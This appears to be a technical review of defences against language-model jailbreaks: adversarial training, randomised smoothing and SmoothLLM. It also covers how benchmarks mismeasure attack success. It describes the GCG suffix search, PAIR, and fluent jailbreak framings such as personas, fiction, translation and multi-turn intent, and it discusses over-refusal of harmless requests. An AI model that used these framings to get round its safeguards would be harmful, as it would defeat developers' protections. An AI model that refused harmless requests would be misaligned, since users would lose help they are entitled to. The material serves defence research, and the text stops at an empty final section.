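# Adversarial training and randomised smoothing as defences against natural-language jailbreaks

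## Jailbreaks and what a defence has to withstand

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are two proposed defences. Both predate chat models and come from work on image classifiers, where an attacker makes a small, measurable change to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs altered to make it fail, so that it learns to handle them correctly. In randomised smoothing, they run a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combine the results, usually by majority vote. A chat model takes text as input, which gives an attacker far more freedom than small changes to a picture do.

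### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. Training on large amounts of web text does not teach it to treat harmful requests differently from others, so developers train it further on examples of good replies.

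*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual first stage. The developer mixes ordinary requests, paired with helpful answers, with harmful requests, paired with refusals, and trains the model to make those replies more probable. The paper cites earlier results in which a model replied safely to about 95% of harmful requests after training on examples of which only about 5% were refusals. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and the developer rewards the ones that score well with human raters or with a model trained to imitate those raters.

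Refusal training teaches the model a tendency from examples rather than a list of forbidden topics, and that tendency can depend on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe sending OpenAI's o3 model two requests for identical technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model refused the request that sounded slightly more malicious and answered the neutral one in full. They attribute this to the training target, because refusal training makes the model judge the user's intent from the request, and a user can hide intent.

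For GPT-5, OpenAI switched from judging the request to judging the reply. Each reply gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product $h \cdot s$. A plainly unsafe reply therefore gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this made replies safer on requests that could serve either innocent or harmful purposes, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones.

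Dependence on wording also causes over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) give the example of a question about where to shoot a good photo. They trace part of the problem to the stock refusal sentence in the training replies, which pushes the model to rely on superficial cues. When they trained on the explanation of the refusal without the stock sentence, wrong refusals fell and safety stayed comparable. Over-refusal matters for any defence against jailbreaks because a model can resist all of them by refusing every request.

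### Strings found by search, and ordinary language

A token-level attack uses an automatic search to find words or characters to add or change in a request, often producing a meaningless string. Many of these attacks add the string to the end of the request as a suffix. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by complying.

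Strings of this kind have two weaknesses, either of which a defender can use. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000 (perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model). They add that the attacks tend to stop working after small edits to the characters.

A semantic jailbreak offers neither. It is a jailbreak in fluent language whose effect lies in its meaning or framing and not in any removable string. The main kinds are:

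- role-play, in which the request comes inside a persona or a story;
- hypothetical framing;
- rephrasing, including appeals to authority or emotion;
- translation, especially into languages that are rare in the training data;
- intent spread over several turns of a conversation, each of which may look harmless alone.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses a second language model to write jailbreak prompts. The second model rewrites the request based on the target model's replies.

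Pratap and colleagues call a prompt semantic if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text and it contains no short run of tokens whose removal would neutralise the attack. The second condition matters more, because defences that delete or scramble part of the input rely on the attack being concentrated in one part.

They then classify PAIR, like GCG, as a token-level attack. Chao and colleagues, who introduced PAIR, describe it as producing semantic jailbreaks, and *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also groups it with the attacks that write natural language. By the two conditions, PAIR seems to be a semantic attack. The classification matters because several defences have been tested against PAIR, and those results are evidence about fluent language only if PAIR's prompts count as fluent language.

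The division into two kinds is also incomplete. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism, one of which covers encoding and obfuscation. A request written in cipher fits neither kind, because it is not fluent and was not produced by a search. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead classifies attacks along overlapping axes, so one attack can combine fluent framing, several turns and the use of software tools. For judging the defences, though, the useful distinction is whether the attack contains a removable string.

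*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a study that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Their recurring strategies were personas without restrictions, storytelling, fictional settings, claims of exemption from the rules and appeals to disregard ethics. All of these are semantic, and the jailbreaks people share publicly are largely in ordinary language. Token-level attacks also matter outside the laboratory, because Zou and colleagues found that a suffix computed on open models often works on other companies' models too, and anyone can copy a suffix.

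*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* summarises two common explanations of why fluent jailbreaks work. The first is that developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and when these aims conflict, a prompt's framing can lead the model to comply. The second is that the model acquires abilities across many languages, formats and genres, while its refusal training covers only some of them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the model's behaviour changes with the surface form of a request even though the harmful intent stays the same.

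### The set of inputs behind a defence

A defence's perturbation set is the set of changes to an input that the defence is meant to withstand. It might contain every change to a picture below a certain numerical size, or, for text, every suffix of up to twenty tokens or every way of swapping one character in ten. Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that the defended model's decision cannot change, or changes only with bounded probability, under any change in a stated perturbation set. Adversarial training of a language model usually comes without a certificate, and its perturbation set is vaguer. The set consists of whatever changes the attack used in training can generate, plus any others the model happens to generalise to.

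Assessing each defence therefore means finding out which set of inputs it covers and whether that set includes what people actually write. A proof that covers every twenty-token suffix can be correct, and useful against suffixes, but have no bearing on a request written as a scene in a novel. Zou and colleagues raised a version of this worry in 2023, observing that practitioners almost never use the leading defences for image models because they are slow, reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and usually stop only a narrowly defined class of attacks.

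A test is also harder when the attack is adaptive, meaning that it is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Pratap and colleagues used a non-adaptive attacker, which took publicly available prompts and did not tune them to any particular defence. A defence that fails against such prompts has failed the easier kind of test, but passing shows little about how it would perform against an attacker who studies it first.

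Recent models refuse most plainly harmful requests without any added defence. In *SoK*, a survey of 116 attacks and 63 defences, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a defence should get credit only for its improvement over the undefended model. They also warn against treating the model's own refusals as evidence that it resists jailbreaks. In their experiments, models that reliably refused plainly harmful requests could still comply with adversarial ones, and the defences sometimes caused substantial over-refusal, loss of usefulness and delay.

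### Why success rates from different studies do not compare

Researchers usually summarise a test as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the attack obtains harmful output. Few teams can read every reply, so they often use a judge model, a language model that classifies outputs as harmful or not. The resulting percentages are mostly not comparable between papers.

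One reason is the number of attempts. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of $K$ replies is harmful. If each reply independently has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time and 90 attempts succeed about 60% of the time, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out. (Ninety is also the most queries that Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR per request, though PAIR learns from each reply, so its attempts are not independent.)

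Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the first attack had 392 replies per request to choose from and GCG had only one. They also sent 160 requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2, an older open model with a reputation for caution, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes output very random. For 83% of the requests, the judge rated at least one reply harmful. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model.

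The choice of requests matters too. Those 160 requests came from the earlier study, which reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of the unaltered requests on the first try. Such rates could mean that the models were unsafe or that the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

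The choice of judge causes the largest discrepancies in measured attack success. Early studies used a keyword rule that counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock phrases, mostly apologies and statements of inability. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes the list. Nguyen and colleagues applied this rule and a judge model to the same translation attack on three models. The success rate was 96.0% under the keyword rule and 2.7% under the judge model. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help to an attacker.

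Judge models make errors. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies, and the judges' agreement with the experts ranged from 66% to 88%. They chose a judge that raised few false alarms but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, on 596 human-labelled replies. The models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies.

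*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse judge accuracy, near chance when measured against 6,642 human labels. However, the human labellers saw only replies that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample lacked easy refusals and was harder than a typical test. The finding still matters for attacks that generate many candidates and keep the one the judge scores highest, because this selects for the judge's mistakes. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

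The effect of judge error is easy to compute. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of real successes and a share $f$ of failures, the expected reported rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Two models that both fail half the time can get different measured failure rates from the same judge. If the judge has $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$ on the first model's replies, the measured rate is 60%. If it has $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the second model's replies, the measured rate is 46%. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% in both cases, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the difference in its error rates.

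Even a perfect judge would not measure how much harm a successful jailbreak could do. Kumari's November 2026 news article *Explained* describes a first attempt at a common scale for this harm by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The scale rates a jailbreak of a model's cybersecurity safeguards by what capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily others can find and use the method.

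Comparisons within one study, using the same requests, judge and number of attempts, are more reliable than comparisons across studies. The most informative number is usually the difference between a model's results with and without the defence. Even this difference can mislead, because a defence can change the style of the replies, for instance by making them garbled, which may change the judge's error rates.

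## Image classifiers, where both defences began

A computer stores a picture as a long list of colour values, and an image classifier turns that list into a label such as "truck". The perturbation set therefore has an exact numerical definition, and the guarantees and drawbacks of adversarial training and randomised smoothing can be stated precisely.

### Training on the worst nearby picture

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label $y$ of a picture $x$ a low probability. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over many labelled pictures. Adversarial training aims instead at

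$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of labelled pictures, $S$ is the perturbation set and $\delta$ is one change from that set. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that makes the model do worst on this picture. The minimum outside is the developer's: find parameters for which even that worst change does little damage on average.

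For small pictures, $S$ usually contains every change that moves each colour value by at most 8/255 of the full range. Digital images store each colour value as a level from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value in the picture at once, each by up to eight levels in either direction.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with a search called projected gradient descent. The search starts from a random point within the allowed range around the picture. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which tells for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, then pulls any value that has left the allowed range back to the edge:

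$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The symbol $\Pi_{x+S}$ stands for that last correction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, they used seven steps of two levels each.

The outer update is an ordinary training step, except that the model trains on the altered picture with the original label. Danskin's theorem shows that this lowers the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and the search has found the true maximum, even though changing the parameters also changes which alteration is worst. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the loss on altered pictures fell steadily in their training runs.

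If the loss were low for every change in $S$, no allowed attack could succeed. Whether training has achieved this depends on how well the inner search finds the most damaging changes. Mądry and colleagues tested the search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures. The searches ended at many different points, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. These results are evidence that the search works but not proof, because a rare and much more damaging change could still exist.

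Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, about eight points below the 95.2% that the same network reached after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

Adversarial training looks much better when compared with no defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that retests published image defences under the same attacks, lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.00% under attack. An early version of the leaderboard listed the Mądry model at 44.04% under attack, close to the original figure.

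These figures assume that the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. When Mądry and colleagues instead computed the alterations on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, the defended model was 86.0% accurate on the altered images. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% when they used a separate copy that had also gone through adversarial training.

### What the search costs in training

Each search step requires one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, about the same computation as an ordinary training update. Training with seven search steps before each update therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

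Cutting the search to a single step reduces computation but can leave the network undefended. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation bounds, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle only the narrow set of alterations those attacks produce. These networks did badly on unaltered pictures and had no resistance to the multi-step search. Network size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the multi-step search, some gave every picture the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training.

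Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed. They ran most of the training on shrunken pictures with a one-step search, then finished with a short phase on full-size pictures with three steps. Using three steps in the long first phase as well doubled that phase's computation without improving robustness. In the final phase, though, going from one step to three raised accuracy under attack from 50.6% to 52.5% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

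They used this recipe to train a billion-parameter model on more than a billion pictures. Training still took about 15 times as much computing as the previous best model. They estimate that using full-size pictures and the strong search throughout would have taken more than 300 times as much.

### The accuracy gap on ImageNet

ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, is a much harder test than CIFAR-10. Researchers usually halve the bound for it, to 4/255 per colour value. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 30 ImageNet models on the RobustBench list for this bound with models that had no adversarial training. The most robust of the 30 classified 78.80% of unaltered pictures correctly and 62.12% under attack. The best undefended model classified 91.0% of unaltered pictures correctly.

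Part of the gap between 78.80% and 91.0% comes from differences in network design and training data. When Bunzel matched each defended model with an undefended one of the same design, the average loss of ordinary accuracy was 8.5 points. This may understate the loss, because many of the undefended figures come from older training recipes that have since been improved. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) avoids this problem by training the same networks with and without adversarial training. The ordinarily trained versions reached 80% to 83%, and adversarial training reduced their ordinary accuracy by roughly 10%.

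The gap has been shrinking. Average ordinary accuracy among the ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter model beat every model on that list, with 83.9% on unaltered pictures and 71.0% under attack. Scale therefore improves both figures, but this model is still wrong on 29% of the test pictures when an attacker can change each colour value by at most four levels.

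### Training against one kind of change

All of these results concern attacks from the perturbation set that the developers used in training, but an attacker can choose another set. Instead of limiting the change to each colour value separately, the set might limit the total size of the changes, which allows drastic changes to a few pixels, or the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). An attacker can also rotate or shift the picture, and even a small rotation can change a large share of the colour values by a lot.

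Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that, in a simple artificial task, resisting one kind of change makes a classifier vulnerable to another. The classifier must guess a label that is either $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label most of the time. Many weak features each correlate very slightly with the label, so they are informative only when added together.

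An attacker who can change every feature by a tiny amount can reverse the weak features' correlation with the label but cannot flip the strong feature, so a classifier that resists this attacker has to rely on the strong feature. If the attacker instead has a limited total change, they can use all of it to flip the strong feature but would achieve little by spreading it over the weak ones, so the classifier has to rely on the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh showed that no classifier can average less than 50% error across the two attacks, the same error as always guessing one label. They proved a nearly identical result for tiny changes to every feature paired with rotations and shifts.

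Real pictures are far more complicated than this task, and Tramèr and Boneh do not treat the proof as evidence that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. The conflict was milder in their experiments, where training one model against several kinds of change usually added 5 to 10% error compared with training a separate model for each kind.

One result was much worse. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers consider easy, a model trained on three kinds of attack seemed robust to all three, but its accuracy was only 52% against attacks that did not use gradients. Training had made the gradients uninformative, so the search that produced the training attacks failed to find alterations that could still fool the model. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who mixes two kinds of change, such as slight noise with a slight rotation. For simple linear classifiers in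 their artificial task, they proved that this attacker is stronger than one who can use either kind but not both, so defending against each kind separately is not enough.

Experiments on larger images gave similar results. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformation, which warps an image slightly, protected poorly against some other changes and sometimes made the model more vulnerable to them. For *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built a set of ImageNet attacks that developers had not used in training, including four new ones, and found that existing defences gave little protection against them.

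The strongest evidence for better transfer comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained only against the per-value limit and then tested against the other two:

| Model, trained on the per-value limit only | Per-value limit | Euclidean length | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model in the comparison | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Billion-parameter model | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The larger model lost almost no robustness when the limit changed to Euclidean length. When the limit was on total change, it kept about two thirds of the robustness it was trained for, compared with 57% for the earlier model. Greater scale can therefore extend protection to attacks not used in training. But all three tests make small changes to colour values and differ only in how they measure the size of the change. They do not include warping, rotation or a different picture of the same thing.

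Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked beyond small changes to images. They took four leading ImageNet models, all adversarially trained with a three-step search, and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two of the models confidently labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and each model matched their choices on about half the trials.

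That average had to be near 50%, because the two models always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them matched the person on every trial. The results from 17 other robust models, which were not used to create the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The models had learned to keep their labels stable when ordinary photographs were changed slightly, but they had not learned human categories in general.

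### How random noise yields a proof

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a model's true robustness, because a better attack may lower it. Image research has many examples, including four published defences on the early RobustBench leaderboard that kept less than 2% accuracy when retested. Researchers can also tailor defences to the standard test, which is why *RobustBench*, the paper on the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

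Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by producing a certificate. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for the method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one for Gaussian noise. They start with any classifier $f$. To classify a picture $x$, they make many copies, add independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value in each copy, and run $f$ on all of them. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most common label:

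$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ returns label $A$ on noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the picture, the noisy copies scatter around $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. When $\delta$ is small compared with the noise, the two distributions of noisy pictures overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. The certificate comes from calculating the most it could change.

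Since $f$ can be any function, it could be the least favourable one that still returns $A$ with probability $p_A$ around $x$. That function returns $A$ on the noisy pictures that become relatively rarer after the shift, and something else on those that become more common. How much rarer or more common a picture becomes depends only on its position along the direction of $\delta$, so the function's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to $\delta$, with $A$ returned on the side facing away from the attack.

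That reduces a problem with many thousands of dimensions to one dimension. Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise follows a bell curve. Write $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a bell-curve variable with standard deviation 1 falls below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for its inverse. The boundary has to lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the centre to leave probability $p_A$ on the $A$ side. When the attacker moves the centre towards the boundary by the length of $\delta$, written $\|\delta\|$, the probability of $A$ falls to

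$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the same reasoning, the probability of the runner-up can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Label $A$ still wins as long as the first quantity exceeds the second. Solving for the length of $\delta$ gives the certified radius:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

An attacker cannot alter the smoothed classifier's label with any change of Euclidean length below $R$, whatever method they use to find it. The proof assumes nothing about how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be made larger without knowing more about $f$, because any longer change would succeed against a flat-boundary classifier.

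### What a certificate takes in practice

The probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ are unknown and have to be estimated by sampling. The usual shortcut is to find a safe lower bound on $p_A$ and set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, as if all remaining votes went to one rival. The formula then simplifies to the two-class version,

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Consider the most favourable case, in which all $n$ noisy copies get the same label. This does not prove that $p_A$ is 1, since a classifier that errs on one noisy copy in a thousand would often get through 100 copies without a mistake. If the true probability is $p$, a unanimous vote happens with probability $p^n$. For 99.9% confidence, the lower bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability is 0.001, which is $0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives:

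| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9332 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many copies increases the maximum radius only about two and a half times. The radius is smaller if some copies get a different label, and there is no certificate if the lower bound on $p_A$ is one half or less.

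More noise increases the largest radius that can be certified, because $R$ is proportional to $\sigma$, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the underlying classifier on noisy pictures. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and it gave the correct label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of pictures. With $\sigma = 0.5$, ordinary accuracy was 57%, and 37% of pictures were correct with a certified radius of at least 1.0. At a radius of 3.0, the best setting certified 12% of pictures as correct.

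Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the picture and took 110 seconds. Classifying without a certificate was much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, and accuracy was 65%. With so few copies the vote was sometimes too close to decide, so the procedure gave no answer for 12% of ordinary pictures. An attacker can exploit this by changing a picture so that the vote is nearly even and the classifier gives no answer.

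The certified radii are small. Within a Euclidean radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one colour value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by eight levels each. A full-size ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). Changing all of them by 4/255, the usual bound in adversarial training, gives a total change of length about 6.1. A certificate with radius 0.5 therefore does not cover the attacks in the ImageNet tests above. If the attacker may change every value, the certificate guarantees protection only up to about a third of one level per value.

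Adversarial training handles larger changes to an image, but only tests support its robustness, and someone may find a better attack. Smoothing covers a smaller set of changes with a proof, which has a small stated probability of error because it relies on sampling. The proof shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct, so a smoothed classifier that labels a truck as a ship can have a large certified radius around that mistake.

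### What both methods take from pictures

Both methods depend on colour values being nearly continuous. Adversarial training searches for attacks by following a gradient, which is useful only if the attacker can change each value slightly in the direction the gradient gives. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise, and its proof relies on the distribution of noisy images changing gradually as the original image changes. Stored images have only 256 levels per colour value, but the levels are close enough together that the gaps hardly matter.

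Both defences also need a way to measure distance between inputs. Adversarial training uses it to define the perturbation set, and smoothing uses it to state the certificate. Mądry and colleagues chose the per-value limit as a rough proxy for whether two images look the same to people, and they called better measures of visual similarity an important direction for research.

Finally, the correct label has to stay the same within that distance. Adversarial training relies on this when it pairs an altered picture with the original label, and a certificate that the classifier's answer cannot change is useful only where the correct label stays the same. Even for pictures, this holds only for small changes. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can move every colour value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, so that no classifier can recover the label. Prompts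 have no ready-made distance within which the label stays the same, since no word is halfway between two others and changing a single word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

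## SmoothLLM: voting over altered copies of a prompt

Randomised smoothing needs noise, but Gaussian noise can't be added to letters, so Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) used random typing errors instead in *SmoothLLM*. They had noticed that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could cut its success rate to below 1%, while ordinary language usually stays readable after a few typos. A defender might therefore alter every prompt slightly to break the attacks, while leaving most honest requests intelligible.

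### The algorithm

SmoothLLM handles each prompt in four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and alter a share $q$ of the characters in each copy at random.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Run a judge on each answer, which returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the others at random.

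Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of alteration. A swap replaces the characters at random positions with random characters from a set of 100. An insertion adds a random character after each chosen position, and a patch overwrites a run of consecutive characters. The alterations can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender does not know where a suffix begins or whether there is one. The method needs no training and no access to the model's parameters, but it needs $N$ answers to every prompt.

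The $N$ answers are usually all different texts, so SmoothLLM votes on the judge's verdicts. When most of the answers are harmful, the algorithm returns a harmful one even though the judge has flagged it, so the protection has to come from the alterations breaking the attack. A developer with a reliable judge could instead withhold flagged answers.

### What the vote can and cannot do

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. The copies are independent, so counting failed attacks is like counting heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin. The defence succeeds if the attack fails on at least half of the copies, which has probability

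$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sum_{N/2 \,\le\, j \,\le\, N} (1-\alpha)^{N-j}\,\alpha^{j}\,\binom{N}{j}.$$

The product $(1-\alpha)^{N-j}\,\alpha^{j}$ is the probability that the attack fails on $j$ particular copies and works on the rest, and $\binom{N}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose those $j$ copies.

Take $N = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.7$. The attack fails on exactly three copies with probability 0.309, on four with probability 0.360 and on all five with probability 0.168. The defence therefore succeeds about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy. The same calculation for other values gives:

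| Probability that one copy breaks the attack | 1 copy | 5 copies | 11 copies | 25 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

More copies help only if $\alpha$ is above one half. Below that, voting weakens the defence, because the attack still works on most copies and the majority outvotes the copies on which it fails.

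The table uses odd numbers of copies. With an even number, a tie counts in the defender's favour, which matters when $N$ is small. With two copies, the attack has to work on both, so the defence succeeds with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^2$. Robey and colleagues tested two copies with 10% of characters swapped. GCG's success rate fell from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna, an open chat model built on Llama, and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

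A defender can also raise the voting threshold, and Robey and colleagues tried a version in which the attack wins the vote only if it works on every copy. With ten copies, this raises the defence's success probability to 97% at $\alpha = 0.3$, but only to 18% at $\alpha = 0.02$. If the attack fails on even one copy, their version answers the unaltered prompt. As written, that rule would give the attacker the reply to the intact jailbreak, which is hard to reconcile with the low attack success rates they report for this version.

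### What k-instability assumes

To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that attacks are fragile in a precise sense. Suppose a prompt consists of a harmful request $G$ followed by a suffix $S$. The suffix is $k$-unstable if the attack still works after a change to fewer than $k$ of its characters and always fails after a change to $k$ or more. For random swaps, this gives

$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)} h_i\, r_i,$$

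with

$$h_i = \frac{\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\,\binom{m_S}{i}}{\binom{m}{M}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_i = \sum_{j=k}^{i} \binom{i}{j}\,\frac{(v-1)^{j}}{v^{i}}.$$

Here $m$ is the length of the prompt in characters and $m_S$ is the length of the suffix. $M$ is the number of positions selected for swapping ($qm$ rounded down), and $v$ is the number of characters to draw from. $h_i$ is the probability that exactly $i$ of the $M$ positions fall inside the suffix, and $r_i$ is the probability that at least $k$ of those $i$ characters change. A selected character may stay the same because a random draw returns the original with probability $1/v$.

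Robey and colleagues print $\binom{M}{i}$ in place of $\binom{m_S}{i}$. This looks like a slip, because there are $\binom{m_S}{i}$ ways to choose $i$ positions in a suffix of $m_S$ characters. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) uses the corrected term. The printed version understates $\alpha$ whenever the suffix is longer than $M$.

The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which about 95 were suffix. With those lengths and $v = 100$, the corrected formula gives these values of $\alpha$:

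| Changes needed to break the attack | 5% of characters swapped | 10% of characters swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.78 |

The result is very sensitive to $k$ and $q$. If breaking the attack takes eight changes to the suffix ($k = 8$), swapping 5% of the prompt's characters ($q = 5\%$) works only when all eight swapped characters are in the suffix. Swapping 10% changes 16 characters, and on average about nine of them are in the suffix.

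This is a weaker kind of guarantee than the one for images. Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes nothing about the classifier and covers every change below a certain size. The SmoothLLM formula assumes the attack is fragile, and a defender who receives a prompt cannot tell whether it is $k$-unstable. The SmoothLLM proof also assumes that altering $G$ does not affect the outcome. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the result with the strict assumption unchanged.

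A fluent jailbreak has no separate suffix, so the whole prompt has to count as $S$ and every alteration falls within it. The defence then depends on whether $M$ typos destroy the attack. If the attack relies on a story or a persona, they probably do not. In that case $k$ is larger than $M$, the sum for $\alpha$ has no terms, and $\alpha$ is zero. Pratap and colleagues point out that the vote then mostly reproduces what the undefended model would have done.

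### Results on GCG and PAIR

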